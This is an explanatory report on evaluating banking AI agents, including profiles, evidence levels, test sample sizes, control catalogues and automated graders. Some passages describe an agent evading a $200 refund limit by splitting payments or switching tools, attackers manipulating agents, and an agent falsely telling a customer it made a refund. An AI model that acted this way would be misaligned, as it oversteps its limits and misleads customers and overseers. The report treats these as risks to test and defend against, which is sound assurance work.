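A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In the draft's example, one floor for an agent that reviews possible financial crime is that it must not invent facts in a written case narrative. A floor for the dispute agent might be that it never tries to refund anyone other than the cardholder. If it tried once in 1,000 test disputes, the bank could not issue the Profile, even if the agent settled the other 999 correctly.

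An assessor can check a floor only over a limited number of runs, so an agent that never attempts a forbidden payment in 100 runs might still do so in the next 1,000. The draft's examples also require an agent to detect the edge of its domain "above the mandatory threshold" without giving a figure, and the draft lists how often to repeat a test as an open research question. Of the eight parts of a behavioural control, a Profile is precise about the deployment, the owner and the evidence, but the threshold and the confidence still need numbers.

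Every Profile expires, in both worked examples after one month or a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that ordinarily void a Profile include a new operating domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. Hsu and colleagues also want each Profile to list which changes need only partial retesting. If the bank raised the dispute agent's limit to $500, it would loosen the control envelope, and the old claim would no longer cover the agent.

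Profiles share the same format, but the strength of their evidence can vary. A Level 1 ("asserted") Profile is based on the bank's own documents and settings, without running the agent. For Level 2 ("validated"), the bank tests the agent in its own environment. For Level 3 ("verified"), a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. In audit terms, Level 1 relies on inquiry and inspection, and the higher levels add tests that others can repeat.

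A bank may have stronger evidence on some axes than on others, so the overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

If an outside assessor has verified the dispute agent's permitted actions and controls (Level 3) and the bank has tested the agent's operating domain (Level 2), but the autonomy tier rests on documents alone (Level 1), the Profile as a whole is Level 1. This stops a bank from claiming the level of its best axis for the whole Profile. Level 3 is also limited because the assessor examines the scope that the bank has defined, and the bank can define it narrowly.

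A separate flag marks agents that an outside assessor has also run in a shared environment on hidden test cases. Only these results are comparable between banks, but they show less about how an agent behaves in its own bank's systems. An earlier MLCommons project, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, is a set of benchmarks in which an agentic product moves up the ladder by meeting reliability thresholds for successive principles, such as staying within set boundaries (MLCommons, 2025). Hsu and colleagues accept such results as supporting evidence but not as a substitute for testing the deployment.

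Some banks will have too many agents to profile each one from scratch. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a single internal platform. For these banks, the draft proposes a Profile for the platform itself, stating a ceiling that no agent on it can exceed. The agents' own Profiles can then refer to the platform's Profile. If one agent exceeds the ceiling, the claim for the platform is false and the Profiles of all the other agents are void.

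### The evaluation method and its limits

The four axes determine the test plan. For the dispute agent, testers would try routine and difficult disputes, requests just outside its domain, and attempts to persuade it to issue a prohibited refund. They would also simulate a failed transaction lookup, contradictory instructions, outdated account data and a clerk who responds slowly to a handoff. A coverage record shows which conditions were tested and where the gaps are.

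Testers run each scenario several times. They set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and report each measure separately instead of averaging them into one score. The measures come largely from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), which proposes twelve, covering consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the input, predictability of failure, and safety, including the severity of errors. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

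Hsu and colleagues list eight limitations. The most basic is that a Profile describes one moment, while the agent and its surroundings keep changing. Test environments also leave out some of the complexity of real use, and banks have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. The draft partly counters that incentive by treating claims without evidence as unprofiled, but Hsu and colleagues say only pilots can show whether such measures are enough.

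A Profile covers only operational reliability. Separate frameworks cover fairness, explainability, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity. This matters for disputes because an agent could follow the bank's refund rules perfectly even if those rules broke consumer law.

The first test in the plan for putting Profiles into practice is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. The authors would count Level 2 as a success if banks found things that surprised them, such as a control that existed only on paper. They would reconsider if Profiles proved expensive to produce or did not help anyone make a decision.

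### Limits in software and limits on behaviour

A bank might promise that the dispute agent cannot refund more than $200 and that it rarely refunds wrongly, but these two promises need different evidence.

The payment system enforces the $200 limit. An auditor can read the setting, check who can change it, and then try to get past the limit. The agent might do so by paying $150 twice on one dispute, splitting a charge into two disputes, refunding in another currency, or using a different tool, such as one for goodwill credits. A single success disproves the claim. If every attempt fails and nobody changes the software, the auditor has good reason to expect the limit to hold for the next 10,000 disputes, because the same code will check each of them.

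The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, uses a similar case in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence that a control exists is the agent's tool permissions, its transaction limits and the log of its tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC leaves it to the bank to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

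If the $200 limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, it is behavioural, meaning the bank relies on the model to follow it. The policy document could have the same wording if the limit were enforced outside the model, so an auditor who read only the policy would miss the difference.

In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a software gate that checks whether a financial agent currently has permission for each action it proposes. For example, a record that sets money aside for a trade does not count as permission to place the trade. Their prototype's decisions matched the reference specification in all 616 test cases they wrote. They call this conformance, not independent evidence of safety. The result shows that the gate follows its rules, but the rules might still allow something harmful.

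The bank has to estimate the rate of wrongful refunds from cases, because no system setting contains it. A demonstration that stops at the first success is weak evidence that the rate is low. It shows only that the agent can do the task, and agents that can do a task often don't succeed on every attempt. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that every model tested was substantially more likely to solve a task at least once in several attempts than to solve it on all of them. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of deciding a particular dispute correctly on each independent run. Over eight runs, it will almost certainly be right at least once, but it has only a 43% chance of being right every time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

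Banks can turn some behavioural limits into software limits. If the rules forbid a refund larger than the disputed charge, the payment system can compare the two numbers and block the payment. Software cannot check in this way whether a customer's description of a faulty kettle is believable. Each rule the bank moves into software leaves fewer kinds of serious error to estimate. However, software limits also delay valid claims. Under the $200 block, a customer with a valid claim for $240 has to wait for a clerk.

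### What the control catalogues test

Many companies start from an existing catalogue of controls. A bank might use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury released in February 2026; or AIUC-1, AIUC's standard. The three differ in how much of the checking covers an AI system's behavior.

| Catalogue | Size | What it covers | Direct tests of behaviour |
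|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 controls in its annex | The organisation's system for managing AI | None with a set pass mark; the organisation defines its own |
| Treasury-backed framework | 230 control objectives | AI risk across a financial institution | Some, most naturally under validation and monitoring |
| AIUC-1 | 49 requirements in early 2026 | An identified AI agent | Six requirements |

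Accredited bodies certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The control closest to a behavioural test requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and the criteria it uses. An auditor can check that a bank has done this for the dispute agent, but the standard sets no maximum rate of wrongful refunds. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a certificate is not a claim about how any particular agent behaves.

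The Treasury-backed framework adapts a general framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a questionnaire places each institution at a stage of AI adoption, and that the framework sorts its objectives by stage, so a bank just starting with AI does not have to address all 230 at once. The framework also draws on SR 11-7, according to KPMG.

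*Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lists seven areas: governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring, third-party risk and consumer protection. Tests of behaviour fit best in validation and monitoring, while governance and third-party risk depend more on records such as policies and contracts. The firm writes that many of the controls correspond to specific system behaviours, owners and evidence, three of the parts a behavioural control needs. But a control objective only describes what a control should achieve, so a bank would still have to supply a figure such as 0.5%.

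AIUC-1 goes furthest in testing agents. It had 49 active requirements after an update in early 2026, according to the vendor Aguardic. AIUC identifies six that involve testing the agent itself: adversarial attacks, harmful output, requests outside its scope, risks that the customer defines, invented facts and the misuse of tools. That is about 12% of the total, though the share may have changed when AIUC released a new version in July. Some of the rest are software safeguards, such as transaction limits and access controls, rather than paperwork.

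The mix of documentation and testing depends on the subject. AIUC cites six of its requirements for the Financial Stability Board's practice on strategic direction and oversight. All six concern documents or reviews, such as an acceptable-use policy and records of who approved changes. It cites nine for the practice on performance management, including all six behavioural tests. A buyer who is told that an agent "meets AIUC-1" should therefore ask for the results of those tests.

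The buyer should also ask which agent the certificate covers. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. He adds that vendors can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. That incentive is real but limited to insured losses, and some wrongful refusals will never lead to a claim.

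### Does certifying a process tell anyone how the agent behaves?

Critics object that these catalogues mostly certify process. A bank could have a complete inventory, a trained committee and a signed policy while its dispute agent wrongly refused one customer in twenty. AIUC concedes part of this in its response to the Financial Stability Board. It distinguishes certification, which ordinarily indicates that a company met specified criteria, from assurance that the controls on a particular deployment work.

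The reply is that auditors can check process repeatedly. Two auditors who examine the same change-approval records will usually agree on whether anyone approved the change, and they can repeat the check next year. When the vendor changes the model, earlier test results go out of date, but a rule that the bank must retest after every change remains useful.

This is a good defence of process controls that force a bank to measure behaviour and act on the result. It does little to defend a policy that requires "appropriate testing", because a bank can comply with that however the agent behaves. With a 0.5% threshold and a required response, an auditor can check whether the bank ran the test each month, whether the reviewers read their assigned files, and whether the head of card disputes stopped the agent when it failed. The auditor should also re-score some of the files independently, since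 a bank can follow every step and still miscount the errors.

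## How many tests does a threshold need?

The bank claims that its dispute agent makes serious errors in no more than 0.5% of disputes, and that it can show this with 95% confidence. A short calculation gives the number of disputes someone has to check. It assumes that the cases are independent, that the bank fixes its test plan in advance, and that the scorer makes no mistakes.

### The zero-failure rule

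Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a share p of all disputes, and the bank tests it on n disputes picked at random. The agent has a 1 − p chance of avoiding a serious error on each dispute, so its chance of avoiding one on all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 100 disputes without a serious error about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), so a clean result on 100 disputes is weak evidence that the true rate is below 0.5%.

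The bank needs enough cases that an agent at 0.5% would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.005)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.7

Showing with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below 0.5% takes 598 cases with no serious error. The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, because ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a threshold of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case, 598 cases take about 150 hours.

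The 95% means that an agent whose true rate is 0.5% or worse will pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

A test plan that allows one serious error needs more cases than one that allows none. If an agent's serious-error rate is p, the chance of seeing at most one such error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When p is 0.5%, this chance falls to 5% at 947 cases. A plan that allows two errors needs 1,258 cases.

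The smallest plan needs the fewest tests, but it fails many good agents. The table shows the chance that an agent passes under each of three plans that support the same claim.

| Agent's true error rate | 598 cases, no errors allowed | 947 cases, one allowed | 2,400 cases, six allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 44% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 74% | 92% | over 99% |

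An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% is well within the tolerance, yet it fails the zero-error test about 70% of the time. A bank that ran this test every month and acted on the result would take a good agent out of service in about eight months of the year. Managers would soon stop trusting the test. Checking 2,400 cases takes four times as much work, but a failure is then better evidence that the agent's error rate is too high.

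### Error bars near zero

Published test scores for AI systems often come without a statement of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a sample from a much larger set and reporting a standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. If a system passes a fraction s of n pass-or-fail questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s.

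This formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the agent makes no errors, s is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which would mean the bank was certain that the agent never makes errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem extends beyond this case. In their simulations with 100 questions, only 92.5% of the intervals contained the true rate, when 95% should have, and the share was lower for smaller tests.

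The choice of calculation can change whether the agent passes. If the bank finds one serious error in 598 cases, the usual formula gives an upper limit of 0.49%, just inside the tolerance, but the exact calculation gives 0.79%, so the agent fails.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian method because the exact method (named after Clopper and Pearson) tends to give unnecessarily wide intervals. This is a small drawback for a control, since it errs towards more testing. The choice hardly matters when there are no errors, as a Bayesian method that starts by treating every error rate as equally likely needs 597 clean cases instead of 598.

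### Cases that resemble one another

Writing 598 realistic disputes is slow, so a bank may instead write 120 templates and produce five variants of each by changing the names, shops and amounts. The resulting 600 cases are not independent, because an agent that misreads one variant will probably misread the others.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 600 cases count as about 200 independent ones. If all 600 pass, the bank can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which is three times its tolerance. Adding variants would barely help, because at this correlation 120 templates never count as more than 240 independent cases,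 however many variants each has.

The bank also can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every case came out the same. It has to take a figure from earlier tests or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. The 600 cases would then count as 120 and support a claim no stronger than 2.5%.

Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. One of them, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. By that measure, the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The effect varies a great deal between tests, and on RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

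Real disputes also come in groups. Forty customers may complain about the same cancelled flight, and a reviewer who draws thirty of those files learns less about the agent than from thirty unrelated disputes.

### Retests and late thresholds

An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing the zero-error test. If it fails, it has another 5% chance each time the bank retests it with 598 new cases. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the bank shows an auditor only the tenth test, a pass will look like stronger evidence than it is. The auditor therefore needs a list of every test the bank started, including those it abandoned.

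A less obvious version looks like careful testing. The bank checks 598 cases and finds one error. Since one error in 947 cases would also be enough to pass, it checks 349 more and finds none. But the agent had two chances to pass, which raises the chance that an agent with a 0.5% error rate passes from 5% to about 7.6%. The bank's confidence is therefore about 92%, not 95%.

Banks can allow for retests if they plan them in advance. With two attempts, each with a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the overall chance of a false pass is at most 5%, and each attempt takes 736 clean cases. Hsu and colleagues suggest additional runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. These runs are a good way to learn how an agent fails, but they should count towards the threshold only if the bank wrote them into the plan.

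Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is worse, because then the agent cannot fail. If the agent makes one error in 598 cases, the result supports a claim of "below 0.8%", and the bank could announce 0.8% as its tolerance. That figure is a fair estimate of the worst plausible error rate, but a tolerance should be based on how much harm the bank would accept, not on how well the agent happened to do. The same problem arises if a bank drops a category of disputes from the count after finding that it contains the errors.

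### Why one run per case is not enough

The best way to estimate an average error rate with 598 runs is to run the agent once on each of 598 fresh cases. But this doesn't distinguish between agents that have the same average error rate and fail in different ways. One agent might have a 0.5% chance of a serious error on every dispute. Another might always get foreign-currency charges wrong, which make up 0.5% of disputes, and never err elsewhere. A customer wrongly refused by the first agent can resubmit and will almost certainly get the right answer. Resubmitting to the second agent is useless, but the bank can fix the problem by sending foreign-currency disputes to clerks.

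Running the same test repeatedly exposes faults that appear only sometimes. If an agent mishandles a particular dispute in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

Repeated runs are no substitute for new cases, though. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M cases and N runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

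(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is how much the success rate varies between cases and w is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only w/N. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have reported 0.025, about a third of the true figure.

Some testers try to avoid the problem by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against this unless the model will also run at the lower setting. Lowering the temperature changes the behaviour under test, and it can hide a weakness if the model then always gets right a question it would otherwise get right 60% of the time. An auditor should check that the dispute agent ran at the same temperature in the test as it does in use.

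### One borrower, 1,500 answers

Wording can affect test results as much as chance does. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (October 2026) tested a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on a simple loan-risk task. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa but wrote in a personal capacity. They told the model that a borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The rules they gave it classed a borrower with no missed payments as medium risk if debt payments were between 30% and 50% of income. This borrower's ratio is 40%, so the correct answer is medium.

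The researchers worded the question five ways and ran each version 100 times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 1,500 runs. The facts and rules stayed the same, but the share of correct answers depended strongly on the wording. When the model was wrong, it called the borrower high risk. Telling it to review the ratio did not fix the error, and some wordings meant to help made the results worse.

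The scoring rule also changed the error rate. Under one wording, the model had to give its classification first and explain it on the next line. In some runs it wrote "High risk", worked out the ratio and then corrected its answer to medium. Those runs are errors if the scorer counts the first label, but if it counts the final one, the model was right in every run with this wording. Which label to count depends on how the bank uses the answer. Software that reads only the first line would treat the borrower as high risk despite the correction.

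All 1,500 runs concern a single borrower. They are good evidence that wording matters, but they can't show how often the model misclassifies borrowers in general.

### Measuring what a control achieves

The same paper has a simple measure of whether a control reduces errors:

E = 1 − (residual error rate / original error rate)

If the dispute agent makes serious errors in 2% of cases, and in 0.5% after the bank adds a second check, E is 75%. A control that doesn't change the rate of serious errors scores zero, and one that raises it scores below zero.

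Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested a control on a harmless task, asking a model to name the best album ever made. At the highest temperature, it chose Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% of 50 runs. They treated that answer as the error and added a sentence to prevent it. "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" cut the share to 4% (E of about 95%). "I don't like Pink Floyd" cut it only to 24% (E of about 71%), although anyone who dislikes the band presumably dislikes its album. In a further test with 300 runs, the model never chose the album when they put the more specific sentence in the same message as the question instead of a separate one. The effectiveness of a control written as an instruction can therefore depend on how the prompt is arranged. By the zero-failure rule, zero errors in 300 runs shows only that the residual rate is below about 1%.

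E has two weaknesses as evidence for an auditor. It measures relative improvement, so a control that cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% has an E of 90%, even though the agent's error rate is still twice the tolerance. It can also be very imprecise, because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If the bank finds 12 errors in 600 cases without the control and 3 in another 600 with it, E is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 95%.

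Garcia-Lorite and Merino list further limits. A sample may miss rare outcomes. When they raised one of the album tests from 50 runs to 300, the number of different answers rose from 7 to 11. Nobody outside the vendor can confirm that repeated calls to a closed model are independent. Testers can't try every wording that customers will use, and each extra condition costs money. The results hold only for the model, prompt and settings in the test.

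### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report how many tasks an agent solves in at least one of k attempts, a measure called pass@k. The stricter measure, pass^k, counts success on all k attempts. If an agent has a chance q of success on each independent attempt at a task, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

pass^k = qᵏ

More attempts raise the first figure and lower the second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each. The study checked the final state of the company's records, so an agent would fail if it told a customer it had made a refund when it had not.

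| Model | Average success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, about eight times as many as it solved on every attempt.

The averages alone don't predict the last column. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). It did so on nearly half the tasks because it was dependable on some and poor on others. A bank therefore has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Milletarì and Kundu also warn against raising an observed success rate to the power k. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, that method gives a 66% chance of eight successes in a row (0.95⁸), while the unbiased estimate is 60%.

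Neither measure is quite the same as consistency. Narayanan and colleagues score a task's consistency as (2q − 1)², which is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if success and failure are equally likely. An agent that fails every time therefore scores 1.

Most customers submit a dispute once, so the success rate on one attempt is the right measure for the 0.5% tolerance, but a fraudster can keep trying. If the agent has a 5% chance of believing a particular false story, someone who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund. For disputes that people can resubmit, the bank needs the agent to succeed on every attempt, or it needs to limit the number of attempts.

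### From an error rate to a loss

An error rate becomes more useful to a risk committee once someone converts it into money:

expected loss = error rate × average cost per error × number of cases

Suppose the agent makes 50 serious errors of $80 each in a month, 30 of them wrong refunds and 20 wrongful refusals. The total harm is $4,000, but the net loss on the bank's books is only $800, because the wrong refunds cost it $2,400 and the wrongful refusals save it $1,600.

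The definition of an error matters just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries under three definitions of failure. Counting gibberish as a failure adds about 610 failures per 10,000 queries for the model GPT-OSS, which produced gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs, and almost none for another model, Gemma.

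Nagaraj and Lee build a fuller version from the formula banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, they substitute the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach.

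If an agent has a chance h of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. A 0.4% chance per step becomes 4.7% over twelve steps. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that the bank cannot recover. To recover any of it, the bank must notice the harm in time and be able to reverse it.

Multiplying the three averages is safe only if the quantities vary independently, and they don't during an attack. Someone who manipulates an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the people who might reverse them, and reaches more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions in which attackers struck 3% of the time. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than $373,000, and attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.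 They chose the inputs for illustration, so the dollar figures aren't estimates for a real bank. But multiplying averages will underestimate losses whenever the same event makes all three parts worse.

### Failures too rare to count

The average cost per error is hard to estimate when a few errors cost far more than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. Scoring scales can obscure the pattern. For example, Narayanan and colleagues use a scale that gives a high-severity violation four times the weight of a low-severity one, but the ratio in money could be many thousands.

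Suppose the dispute agent has a fault that exposes customers' card details once in 100,000 disputes, at a cost of $2 million each time. The exposure would happen about once every ten months, and the expected loss would be $200,000 a month, twenty times the most that the bank could lose from wrong refunds at its tolerance. A test with 598 cases has a 0.6% chance of revealing the fault. The bank would need about 300,000 clean cases, or two and a half years of disputes, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. At the same confidence, 598 clean cases rule out only rates above 0.5%, and a rate of 0.5% would mean an expected loss of $100 million a month.

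Better formulas do not remove this difficulty. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the exact method needs a very large sample just to show that their rate is above zero.

Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures a failure under conditions that make it more common, then extrapolates to the conditions of interest. For comparison, one direct count found 8 failures in 100,000 runs, and even that many runs left a 95% interval of about 3 to 16 failures per 100,000. The extrapolated estimates become less certain the further they are from the measured conditions, and the published error bands don't account for the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

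Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a bank must make irreversible harmful actions impossible, for instance by taking away the agent's access to card details, rather than set a tolerated rate for them. In their simulation, human review left about 6.6 irreversible events per 10,000 sessions, or about 660 a year for a bank with a million sessions a year. Their formal proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. That holds for an agent that acts immediately, but not for one whose payments wait in a queue until a clerk releases them.

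## Can the people and models that grade the tests be trusted?

The figure of 598 clean cases assumes that whoever scores the cases makes no mistakes. If a reviewer misses one serious error in five, the bank needs 748 clean cases to support the same claim, because the agent's serious errors show up in the scores only 80% as often.

Human reviewers are also slow. At 15 minutes a file, reading all 10,000 disputes from one month would take 2,500 hours. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports 24 to 36 minutes for a customer-service case, and *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports tens of hours per annotator for one investment report. Companies therefore use automated graders, which are language models that score the outputs of another AI system. Bhattacharyya and colleagues see them as a way to reach a meaningful sample size, but want banks to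 calibrate the graders against human judgement and find out how often they are wrong.

### How an automated grader works

A developer builds a grader by giving a model instructions, a scoring guide and usually some examples. For the dispute agent, the developer might instruct the model to decide whether a refund or refusal broke the bank's rules. The scoring guide would turn those rules into separate questions, such as whether the customer complained in time. The examples would be old disputes with agreed verdicts. Software then gives the model one file at a time and stores its verdict and stated reason.

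The scoring guide makes a large difference to how closely a grader agrees with experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a grader's scores correlated with those of finance experts at 0.20 without a guide and 0.63 with one. For *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues had 182 finance and law professionals write questions and guides with 10 to 30 criteria each. Every criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to apply it.

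Graders still overlook stated requirements and invent new ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a grader that failed an answer for not saying that a software filter was necessary. The criterion only required the answer to describe the filter, which it did.

A grader is therefore a model that needs validation and its own entry in the inventory. The April 2026 guidance doesn't cover graders because, like the agents they grade, they are generative AI.

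In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) describe a grader that was already in production when they first compared it with human reviewers. Their grader checked whether database queries written by other models answered the questions asked. On a set of 234 mostly contested cases, it had wrongly rejected 77% of the sound queries, mostly because it saw unfamiliar but legitimate codes in the data and faulted the queries for including them. When the researchers stopped showing it the data, the share of sound queries it rejected fell to 7%, but the share of bad queries it missed rose from 14% to 60%. Switching to a stronger model worked better than any of the new instructions they tried.

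### What a grader's mistakes do to a low error rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of serious errors it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound cases it passes. Suppose the bank's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, so it wrongly flags 2% of sound cases. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, a month's disputes look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
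|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound decisions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The grader flags about 2.4% of disputes, nearly five times the true error rate, and five out of six flags are false. It would flag 2% of an agent's decisions even if the agent never made a serious error.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

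true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the dispute agent, this gives (0.0239 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.5%, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, the flagged rate and the false-flag rate, so a small error in either one makes the result badly wrong. If the bank believes that the grader wrongly flags 1.5% of sound cases, the formula gives a true rate of 1.13%, more than twice the tolerance. If it believes the figure is 2.5%, the result is −0.14%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here, since using 70% instead of 80% raises the result only to 0.57%.

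The bank can learn the false-flag rate only by having people check the grader's work. If they check 1,000 sound disputes and find 20 false flags, the 95% margin is about ±0.9 percentage points, which is wider than the tolerance. Narrowing it to ±0.1 points would take about 75,000 sound disputes. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled cases produce an interval 10 points wide. That may be enough to compare two chatbots that are right 60% and 80% of the time, but it is twenty times the bank's tolerance.

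The correction can also fail if the bank reuses old calibration figures after changing the agent's model. Lee and colleagues show that reuse works if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. Fiedler measured graders by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Sharing calibration data between two models could make the more accurate one appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

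### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and model grades. The model grader scores every case, people score a random sample of them, and the average difference between the two sets of scores in that sample corrects the model grader's overall result.

Suppose the grader flags 2.39% of the 10,000 disputes. People then read a random 600 of them and find 3 serious errors, while the grader had flagged 14 of the same 600. The grader therefore overstated the sample's error rate by 11 cases in 600, or 1.83 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the whole month is 2.39% − 1.83% = 0.56%. The bank doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity, and the grader can be biased as long as the human sample is random and the human labels are good.

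How much the grader adds depends on how closely its scores follow the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the effective number of human labels:

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human-labelled cases, N is the total number of cases and ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader with a ρ² below 0.2. The bank's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, but its ρ² is only about 0.13 because most of its flags are false. Combining its scores with the 600 human labels therefore gives about the same precision as 680 human labels alone. If the same grader looked for a fault that occurred in 20% of cases, such as an unclear refusal letter, ρ² would be about 0.67 and the 600 labels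 would give the precision of about 1,600.

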